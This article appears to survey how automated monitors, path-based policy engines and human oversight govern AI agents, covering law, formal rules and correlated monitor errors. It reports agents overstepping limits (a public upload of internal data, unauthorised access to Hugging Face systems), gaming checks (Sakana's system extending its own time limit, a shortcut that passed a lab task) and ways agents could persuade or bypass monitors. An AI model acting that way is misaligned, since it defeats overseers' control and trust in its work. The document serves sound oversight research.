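# Automated monitoring of AI systems as a complement to written policy

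## What written policy, automated monitoring and human oversight are

Automated monitoring uses software to review what an AI system does and to flag or block whatever breaks a rule. The software, called an automated monitor, is often an AI model itself. Organisations use it alongside two older ways of managing risk, written policy and human oversight. Written policy sets out rules for people, companies or AI systems to follow. Human oversight is supervision by people and institutions, from a manager who checks a result to a regulator who can fine a company.

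Interest in monitoring has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. Because they use these tools, agents can delete files or send emails by mistake, as well as write bad text. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the basic reason to monitor agents in use is that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

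The vocabulary is still unsettled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US standards institute NIST. Several of these categories concern ordinary matters such as whether a service stays online. The monitoring discussed here is closest to what they call compliance monitoring, which checks whether a system follows the regulations and directives that apply to it.

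### Four kinds of written policy

Law binds companies and public bodies whether or not they agree to it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, part of the EU's AI Act, sets out the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, for example in hiring. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the authorities. Authorities would learn of a breach mostly from the deployer's own reports or by asking to see the logs. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian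 regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main list of high-risk uses.

A company's policy on staff use of AI binds the people who work there. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *AI policy guide and template* (2026), an Australian government model, presents such a policy as the reference for staff and auditors who want to know how the organisation approaches AI. An employment contract cannot bind an AI agent, so a person has to be accountable for it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI policy template* (2025) requires organisations to choose an accountable person for each AI system before adopting it. The sample text in IBRS's *Responsible AI Usage Policy* (2026) obliges employees to report suspected violations to an AI officer, which depends on a colleague noticing them. Australia's Finance Department also requires staff to register certain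 uses that involve personal or classified information, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. A committee can learn from a register what staff plan to do with a tool, but not what the tool then did.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also write safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework binds the company that wrote it, but until recently a company that broke its own framework risked little beyond embarrassment. California's SB 53 changed that for large developers by introducing penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

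Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes two main ways the state would learn of problems. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and staff have anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Both routes depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem. Outsiders may not know whom to ask, since Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* lists the power to pause or restrict a model among the responsibilities with no publicly named owner.

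Written instructions to the model are an unusual form of written policy. A developer or customer gives them to the model before it starts work, and they are not legally binding. Training makes a model inclined to follow them, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't, and it shouldn't be relied on to report its own breaches. A breach shows up in the record of what the model did or in the damage it causes.

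One rule can exist in several of these forms at once. For example, privacy law may bind a company to a rule against sending customer data outside the company, the staff policy binds the manager who sets an agent to work, and a line in the agent's instructions steers the agent. The developer's safety framework would probably not include the rule, because such frameworks deal with catastrophes.

### One action, from log to decision

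Suppose a company gives an office agent access to its email, shared drive and customer database, and instructs it in writing not to send customer data outside the company. A manager asks the agent to send the finance team a list of overdue accounts. The agent's upload to the shared drive fails, so it prepares to finish the job by putting the file on a public sharing site and emailing finance the link.

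*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Claude could not save a report to an internal drive, so it tried to post the file on a public code-sharing site. An automated check denied the action and asked the user what to do next.

To catch the office agent, a monitor needs a record of the agent's run. The full record, called a trajectory, contains the instructions the agent received, the text it wrote and the actions it took. Logs often hold less than that. *guardscope* (2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent can act, and starts from the fact that a check covers only the actions that pass the point where it sits. A monitor on the email tool would miss the upload to the sharing site. One placed deep in the operating system would detect nearly every action but not the contents, so it might record a connection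 to an outside server but not that customers' names were sent through it.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A line in it about using a public site "for now" could reveal a planned upload before it happens. Monitors may read the chain of thought, the actions, or both. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds two other sources of evidence: messages between agents, and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. A system's monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from this evidence what the system is doing.

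More evidence is not always better. The check that Anthropic built for Claude Code, its coding agent, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose. The reason, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that an agent could otherwise talk the monitor into a bad decision. The same system is a reminder that monitors do not replace written rules. It works from more than twenty of them, including one against sending internal data outside, and users can add their own. (Translating a rule into a form that software can check automatically is called policy as code.)

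The monitor then returns a verdict, which in the design *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes is pass, hold or block. Hold is for weak evidence or for risk that has accumulated over several steps. Some such option seems necessary, because looking up overdue accounts and saving a spreadsheet are each harmless, and opening a sharing site usually is too, but doing all three in sequence breaks the rule.

A monitor's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of real violations that it fails to flag. Its false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A reader needs both to judge a monitor. Suppose the office agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 20 of them break the rule. A monitor with a 10% miss rate flags 18 of the 20. If its false alarm rate is only 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless actions. The reviewer then gets about 118 flags, and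 about 100 of them are false alarms. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would usually miss more violations.

Escalation means passing a flagged case to a person with authority to act on it, and not every flag needs it. Claude Code's check normally sends a refusal back to the agent, with a reason, and lets it look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Escalation also needs someone to receive the case. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, criticises teams for pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that is enough. By its account, evidence consists of a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for passing on the case and a record of what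 happened.

The reviewer then allows the action, blocks it, or tries to undo it. Allowing the office agent's action might be right if, for example, the file holds only invoice numbers. If the check took place after the action, the reviewer can no longer block it but can try to undo it.

### Checking before, during and after

A check before the action makes the agent wait. If the check blocks the action, the file is never sent and there is nothing to repair. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes two versions of this check. A system can review the whole plan before the agent starts, which requires a complete plan. It can also review each action as it comes, which still works when the agent improvises but cannot assess steps the agent has not yet produced. The office agent decided to use the sharing site only after an upload failed,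 so a review of its original plan would have found nothing wrong.

Waiting for a monitor's verdict can slow an agent substantially. *The Agent Knew* (2026) timed an AI monitor that reasons before it gives a verdict. One call took about 33 seconds, while the three agents under test took roughly 6, 9 and 30 seconds per turn. Excluding tool time, a full check at every turn would make a run between two and seven times as long. Designers therefore check selectively. Claude Code's check skips file reads, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. A quick yes-or-no filter screens all other actions, and only those it flags get the slower check.

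A monitor can also check a run without stopping it. *Cadence* (2026) describes one named Wink, which inspects the trajectory at fixed intervals. The agent loses little time, but a serious error can become unrecoverable before the inspection ends. With the timings above, the fastest of the three agents would take five more turns during a 33-second check, and publishing a customer list takes only one turn.

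Review after the run does not slow the agent down, but any harm has already happened by then. Sometimes the harm can be undone. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of bank fraud, which a bank may discover after the payment has gone through and still reverse. A customer list posted on a public site is worse, because the company can delete the page but cannot recall the copies. Late review still lets the company stop a repeat, warn others, and give managers a reason to be careful next time. But if harm happens faster than anyone can react, only a check before the action will prevent it.

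### Oversight and control

Oversight means watching and judging what a system does, while control means being able to intervene. People often confuse the two, but a flag is useful only if someone can act on it. A compliance officer who reads on Monday about an agent's upload on Friday, and has no power to suspend the agent, has oversight without control. A network setting that blocks every public sharing site provides control even if nobody is watching.

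Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight slightly differently. They reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, and put governance and after-the-fact review under "oversight". Their main conclusion, that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control, holds under either definition. The terms used in products and laws don't reliably show which is meant. Dantas and colleagues found "runtime monitoring" applied both to systems that only report violations and to systems that stop them. The AI Act's "human oversight" includes authority, so it also covers some control. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, a standard for Australian government agencies, sets a more practical requirement that operators must understand when, why and how to intervene.

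### Where opinion divides

Few people would rely on only one of these instruments, but they disagree about which to rely on most. Some think written rules fail unless systems enforce them, so effort should go into turning policy into automated checks. Others would keep responsibility with people and institutions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that human oversight will always be necessary because failure is a normal part of how agents work. An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan, and again when it carries out the plan. A third group would combine rules, monitors and people in layers, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses.

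Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether written policies change what people and companies do when nothing enforces them, how much misconduct monitors catch, and whether monitors will keep catching it as AI systems become more capable. The experts whom UK AISI interviewed were divided on whether watching and controlling an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm. It also matters what human reviewers add after a monitor's first reading, and who checks the monitor. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as a question practitioners have not settled.

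## The case that written rules fail unless systems enforce them

People who doubt written rules mostly want software to apply each rule to every action an agent takes, rather than fewer rules. They think a rule that exists only as text is closer to a request. Several arguments lead to this view, and some are better than others.

### Reasons for doubt

The simplest argument is that a written rule prevents harm only if something detects the breach or stops the action. Text can do neither, so the protection has to come from outside it. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) applies this argument to the documents that developers publish about their models, which describe training and testing but cannot enforce how a system behaves in use.

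This argument is harder to make about instructions to a model, because the model reads them and is trained to follow them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that an instruction makes a bad action less likely but doesn't rule it out. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a test in which a customer-service agent had a simulated airline's written policy. Of the agent's 353 actions that changed data, such as cancelling a booking, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. The agent ran on a small open-weight model, and a leading model would probably do better, so the result shows that instructions can fail badly but not how often they fail in general.

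Organisations may also have little incentive to report their own breaches. An organisation usually learns of a breach before outsiders do, reporting it hurts the organisation, and the penalty for staying silent may be small or unlikely. If all of that holds, many breaches will go unreported. California's law fits these conditions fairly well, since it relies on reports from inside the company and its maximum penalty per violation is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. Only compliance studies can show whether companies act on these incentives. Automatic logs would help because they record a breach whether or not anyone wants to report it, but a company that controls the log can still withhold it.

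Written rules can also be too vague to enforce. "Use customer data responsibly" does not settle whether an office agent may email a list of overdue accounts to an outside accountant. Two honest reviewers could disagree, and neither could prove a breach. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) notes that nobody can formally define a violation of a rule with subjective terms, and so assumes that policies contain no such terms. Even rules that look exact can be unclear. The airline's policy in the NOMOS experiment requires the agent to list the details of a change and get a "yes" before making it. If one "yes" covers several changes announced together, the share of violations drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. Software cannot apply a vague rule either, but writing a rule as code forces someone to settle its meaning before the agent acts.

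Written rules also go out of date. A company can change an agent's model, instructions or tools in a day, while a committee takes months to revise a policy and a legislature takes years. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its main high-risk duties still do not apply. Mavračić calls the growing gap between documented duties and the running system "policy drift". The argument is weaker for general rules, since a ban on sending customer data outside the company will not be out of date by next year. Code also goes out of date, since a check on an agent's email tool does not cover messages sent through a chat tool added later.

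Kaptein and colleagues' main argument is that an agent's behaviour depends on its path, meaning the sequence of steps it takes. Approval at design time covers what the agent is allowed to do, but the agent chooses its steps as it runs. Two runs of the same task can differ, and many violations come from a combination of steps that are each harmless. So nobody can approve the agent's behaviour in advance. This is probably the best of the arguments, since it would hold even if everyone were honest and every rule were clear.

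The last argument is about the number of actions people would have to review. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 10,000 actions a month. At ten seconds per action, reading them all would take about 1,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for almost nine people. Asking for human approval only before important actions reduces the load, but reviewers facing long records under time pressure may approve them without much thought. This is a good reason to have software filter the actions, but not necessarily to have it make the final decision.

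### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues propose a formal definition of a rule that takes the path into account. A path is a list of steps, and each step has a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a handover to another agent. Before each new step, a component called the policy engine evaluates every policy as a function:

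π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the agent's path so far, and s is the action it proposes next. Σ is the state of the organisation, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. The result is the probability that s would violate the policy.

The function has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor can then reproduce any decision from the log. Under this definition, ordinary access control is a very simple policy that uses only A and the type of s, and returns 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy, because it changes what the agent is likely to propose without evaluating anything.

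The engine combines the scores of all policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the engine allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers", which can mean giving the agent a hint or asking a person. The organisation sets a risk budget, B, and tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below B. The goal has to include useful work because an engine that blocked everything would never exceed the budget.

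The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and violations of rules about the same email usually aren't. Many low scores can also produce a high combined score. Twenty policies that each return 5% give 64%, and the paper acknowledges that this could block an action that no single policy would. The budget, taken literally, counts only the score at a task's last step, so an agent that emailed customer records and then saved a harmless note would finish with a score of zero.

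### One rule, worked through

Written as a function, the rule "no external email after reading customer records" returns 1 if s is an email to an outside address and P contains a step that read customer records, and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with a check on single actions, for an agent permitted both to read records and to send email.

| Step | Check on the single action | Rule on the path |
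|---|---|---|
| Run 1: read a supplier's price list | Allow | 0, allow |
| Run 1: email the supplier | Allow | 0, allow |
| Run 2: read customer records | Allow | 0, allow |
| Run 2: build a spreadsheet | Allow | 0, allow |
| Run 2: email the supplier | Allow | 1, block |

The check on single actions receives "email the supplier" in both runs, so it must produce the same result for each. Removing the agent's email permission would prevent the breach but would also stop the first run. A filter that scans the email might detect a customer's name but would probably miss a summary based on the records. The path rule can do better with a single stored flag, which the engine switches on when the agent reads customer records.

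If the agent hands its spreadsheet to a second agent, the flag has to go with it. The second agent's own path doesn't include reading customer records, so the engine can catch the email only through Σ.

As written, the rule is also too strict. After reading the records once, the agent could not even send a restaurant booking. Kaptein and colleagues describe two softer versions. One scores an outside message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, so level 3 of 4 gives a score of 0.75. The other allows the message if the path contains a human approval, but as they state it, any earlier approval would count. Yu and colleagues' system avoids this problem because each confirmation expires as soon as the agent acts on it.

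Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a working system for rules of this type. They write policies in Datalog, a language originally made for querying databases. One of their rules reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The system blocks any action that would send sensitive information outside if untrusted input may have influenced the action. Other rules pass the labels for untrusted and sensitive information from step to step, so a spreadsheet made from customer records is labeled "secret", as is an email that depends on the spreadsheet. Yu and colleagues report that the system raised the pass rate on six selected customer-service tasks from 58% to 98%.

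### What the extra memory catches

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to enforce a limit on the total calendar information an agent could disclose. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose left 20 breaches, which is no real improvement. A guard that kept a running total left none, and it blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. The test covered only one task, and a second model never broke the rule even without a guard, but the results are clear evidence that the last guard worked because it tracked the total rather than because it was more cautious.

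The same paper proves that even a monitor that sees an entire run cannot enforce some rules. Suppose an assistant may use the fact that a slot in someone's calendar is busy, but not the reason. If the slot holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers ten o'clock, but if it holds a confidential job interview, the assistant offers eleven. Either offer is fine on its own, and only comparing the two runs shows that the confidential reason affected the choice. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot catch the violation.

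Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models on such a pair of runs. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never objected in 30 trials and the ninth objected in three. When they saw both runs together, eight caught the problem every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials. A rule against discrimination in hiring seems similar, because a single rejection letter doesn't prove discrimination. A path policy would need to store and compare runs to enforce such a rule. Prevention may be easier, since an assistant that sees only "free" or "busy" has no secret reason to use. It is also unclear how often agents do this in practice, as the researchers found no case in 80 trials with one Claude model.

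An agent can breach a policy by skipping a step, such as checking a customer's identity. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, argue that blocking individual actions does little to guide an agent through a procedure. They turn the policy into a map of the whole workflow, and after each user message a verifier uses the map to tell the agent which step is due.

### Policy Cards and Policy as Prompt

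Both proposals translate ordinary documents, but in different ways. A Policy Card is a structured file that people write and attach to a deployed agent. Its ten sections cover matters such as scope, logging and who may change the policy. The central section lists rules, each naming an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or escalate).

Mavračić gives the example of a payments agent at a bank. The card allows a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70, along with a few other conditions. It escalates a payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and denies any payment that matches a sanctions list. A compliance officer could read and correct these rules, which is an advantage over rules embedded in program code.

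The evaluation is thin. Mavračić wrote example cards for banking, medical triage and military planning, and confirmed that they pass an automatic validator, which checks a card's form, for instance that dates are in order and every effect is one of the three permitted. The paper reports no measurements of an agent working under a card. Passing the validator doesn't mean that the rules cover every case. None of the three payment rules in the paper allows, escalates or denies a payment of 500 to a new payee. The paper prints only a selection of the rules, so another rule may cover this payment, but none of the validator's listed checks would find such a gap.

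It also matters who applies the card. Mavračić suggests that a separate gateway could do it, or the agent could read the card and check itself. The second option brings back the original problem of relying on the agent to follow the rules. Kaptein and colleagues regard checks inside the agent as self-regulation, because an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) leaves more of the work to AI. A model reads design documents and extracts the rules about what an application may receive and produce. The system sorts these rules into a "policy tree" and turns them into a prompt with examples of acceptable and unacceptable cases. Security engineers review the prompt, and then a second model uses it to judge each input and output.

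Kholkar and Ahuja, who work at the data-storage company Pure Storage, tested this on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for security operations. The system was weaker at extracting rules than at enforcing them. The best model found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified by hand in the first application and 19% in the second. To test enforcement, they used 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, and the best model judged between 68% and 73% correctly. They report only accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of the errors were missed violations and how many were false alarms. Newer models would probably score higher. They call the system useful as a first line of defence, but concede that the test sets were small, that they put more effort into prompts for GPT models, and that they cannot release the documents.

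This system judges messages one at a time, so it has the weakness shown in the worked example. In one of the paper's illustrations, the system allows the request "Send to sample@gmail.com" because it contains no identifiable personal data. But whether the request is safe depends on what the agent is about to send.

### What translation into code loses

The best measurements of this come from Yu and colleagues at Corners, a company that has not released its code. In their system, a language model reads each sentence of a policy and proposes rules, using a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary software then checks the rules for defects, and a simple gate enforces those that pass. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the actions that changed data. On similar retail tasks, they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten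 rules, which makes the result more credible. The airline agent made a third as many changes, because the gate refused so many, but it completed its tasks at least as often as before.

But many of the proposed rules were unusable. The software had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have served a customer.

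Other errors produce a rule that runs but enforces the wrong thing. In a telecoms test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. The rule passed the structural checks, and the researchers found the error only by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Translation can also omit part of the policy without anyone noticing. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 concerned two clauses that no compiled rule covered.

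Discretion is harder to recover once a rule is automated. The bank's Policy Card compares a risk score with 0.70, but someone still has to decide what counts as risky, and the score hides that judgement. A person can also recognise a reasonable exception that an automated rule may miss. Yu and colleagues wrote a security policy for an office-messaging test, and the resulting rule let the agent act only on channels, people and links that the user had named. The rule cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success at legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of that work involved tasks such as summarising an article that a colleague had posted, and the rule could not distinguish such a link from one planted by an attacker.

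### Limits that the authors concede

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of the three are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product is their example implementation. They acknowledge that its scores are not yet real probabilities. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such actions turn out to be violations, but nobody has enough labelled records to check, so for now it only indicates severity. This undermines the risk budget, though simple yes-or-no rules don't need one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes a step towards better numbers by attaching probabilities to the basic facts in an agent's record and calculating what follows from them, but someone still has to supply those initial probabilities.

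Enforcement is also only as good as the policy. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the rules accurately express what the user wants, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit.

A check before an action can miss a breach that develops during the action, such as when a person walks into a robot's workspace after the robot has started to move. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Checks beforehand intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but methods that relied only on these checks detected none of the violations that arose later. Adding a monitor during execution raised detection of those later violations to 61.3%.

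Agents that write and run their own code are harder to check, because the policy engine may register a whole script as one step and may not detect everything the script does. For high-risk uses, Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a controlled environment. They also assume that agents do not plan around the checks, which they consider reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but call "a fragile assumption".

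## The case for keeping responsibility with people and institutions

Even if a monitor caught every breach, someone would still have to decide what counts as a breach, who pays for the damage, and what happens when the monitor is wrong about a person. Those who would keep responsibility with people and institutions think software can't make these decisions. Many of them also doubt that one AI system can reliably check another.

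### What written rules do that software cannot

A monitor needs a standard to apply. Suppose the office agent tries to email customer data to the company's outside accountants. Whether the monitor should block the email depends on what the company owes its customers, and records of past emails can't establish that. A programmer could decide it in code, but would then be making company policy, probably without the authority.

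Written law also decides who is liable. Under California's AB 316, according to a State Assembly analysis, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Digital Policy Alert records that the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts connects it to a point IBM made in 1979, that a computer cannot be accountable, so the people behind it must be. The law removes only this defence, and a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. But if the office agent publishes a customer list, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

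Fair punishment usually requires a rule that people could have known beforehand. A company can discipline a manager for exporting customer data if its staff policy forbids such exports. A monitor's risk score of 0.8 is a poor reason to discipline anyone, because employees have no way to know which actions would get that score.

A written rule also gives people grounds for appeal. A rejected job applicant can argue that a hiring criterion is unlawful, or that the employer applied it to the wrong facts. An unexplained score gives the applicant much less to challenge. European law already limits how far organisations can rely on such scores. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) notes that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made by machines alone.

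These are good reasons to have written rules, but they aren't reasons to reject monitors. A customer can't use a right to appeal or sue if they never learn that an agent leaked their data.

### Delegated discretion

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh for Data & Society, starts from the idea that people delegate more to an agent than to most tools. They delegate the judgement about how to carry out a task as well as the action itself, which Passi and Singh call "delegated discretion". For example, in 2024 the company Sakana AI built a system to run scientific experiments on its own. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

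Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that tests coding agents. One task was to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

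A check on the final number could not have caught this error. A monitor that read the whole trajectory might have caught it if someone had given it the lab's rule of averaging per fly first. So the case is better evidence that people must supply the standard than that AI monitors can't apply it.

Passi and Singh mainly criticize the use of a "human in the loop", a person whom a company assigns to approve an agent's actions. They argue that this person can intervene effectively only with enough knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing and real control over it. Otherwise, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

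One proposal would make oversight a duty of the organisations that build and adopt agents. Before adopting an agent, an organisation should secure access to incident logs, the right to an independent assessment, and clear rules on how long to keep data. It should also decide who can halt the agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and give those people time for the work.

The fieldwork covers benchmark tasks in one lab, so it shows how failures can go unnoticed but not how common they are. Some of the report's evidence also supports using monitors. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Few people would read all that, but software can do so easily. But Passi and Singh reject one kind of automated audit, asking the agent to explain itself, because its explanation may be incomplete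 or wrong.

### Detecting a failure and governing its causes

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) applies the argument to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh objects to describing the agents as "going rogue" because the phrase draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

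Suppose a monitor blocks the office agent's upload to a public sharing site. This prevents the harm, but the shared drive is still broken, the agent still has access to the whole customer database, and another agent may try the same thing tomorrow. Governing the conditions that led to the upload means repairing the drive, narrowing the access, or deciding that agents shouldn't do this job. A monitor could recommend any of these, but someone with authority over the budget and the staff has to choose.

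Singh gives two reasons why better detection may not lead to better decisions. First, each team gets only part of the evidence. A researcher notices odd behaviour in a transcript, a security team gets an alert about credentials, and an infrastructure team deals with a faulty service. Each team may solve its own problem without anyone assessing the evidence as a whole. Second, people get used to warnings. In a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which each decision that a risk was manageable made the next problem easier to accept. Singh therefore wants a safety team to assess all the other teams' findings before work restarts, with the power to refuse a restart, and wants the company to record its reasons for any restart.

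The first problem is partly technical, and a monitor with access to every team's records might connect those records faster than a committee could. During the tests in the incident, OpenAI was not running its current monitor of models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Still, the alert would have helped only if someone had been willing and able to stop the tests.

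### Accountability

In *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?* (Barry, 2025), the consultant Patrizia Bertini says that "accountability can't be automated," and the ethicist Ann Skeet defines accountability by who bears the consequences of failure. A company can switch off or replace a failed monitor, but it can't make it pay compensation.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that the prospect of consequences restrains people before anything goes wrong. A scientist who has to rescue a failed physics simulation knows that a reckless shortcut could harm their career. An AI agent with the same task might drop a diagnostic check to get the simulation running, and the people around it would bear the consequences. An automated monitor has no career to protect either, so adding one doesn't restore that restraint.

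Some philosophers think there may be nobody to hold responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces this "responsibility gap" to Matthias, who argued that no human can be responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. The paper goes further and offers a proof that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions. If those conditions hold in practice, they are as much a problem for relying on institutions as for relying on monitors.

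A person who lets an agent handle dozens of messages an hour can't foresee the one that causes harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers a good solution, which is to judge how she delegated the work instead of the single action. Others can ask whether she told the agent what to protect, such as confidentiality, and whether she checked its work as often as the risk required. This standard leaves no gap in responsibility, but it is fair only if she had the time and authority to check. Otherwise it would produce the moral crumple zones that Passi and Singh describe.

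Monitors can make it easier to judge who is responsible for a harm. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes records that investigators could use to work out which agent's conduct caused a harm, on the grounds that accountability requires such evidence. The need for a person to answer for the monitor's failures as well as the agent's is therefore no reason to do without a monitor.

### Shared blind spots

If a monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent, its approval is weak evidence that the agent was right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models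 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as capability rose. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers fail together. Applied to monitors, it says:

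joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each monitor misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If ρ is 0.36, both miss about 4.2%. Choosing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 in the experiments, which used 15 open-weight models, with one method of reading the models' judgements. In the example, that would reduce the joint miss rate to about 3.3%. The formula helps explain why Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing families, and why a more accurate second monitor may be better than a more unusual one.

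Adding more monitors also helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how sentences relate to each other, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes the panel was worth is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Human annotators were worth between four and six by the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

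The best single model did about as well as Kohli's whole panel, or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, the panel beat every individual judge, even though its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Panels can therefore be useful, but the number of judges is a poor guide to how useful they are.

None of these experiments tested monitors on agents' actions, and the difference could matter. Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem for honest errors than for deliberate shortcuts. If an agent mistakes a public folder for a private one, a monitor built on a similar model may well make the same mistake. If the agent correctly identifies the folder as public but uses it anyway, the monitor only has to detect what happened.

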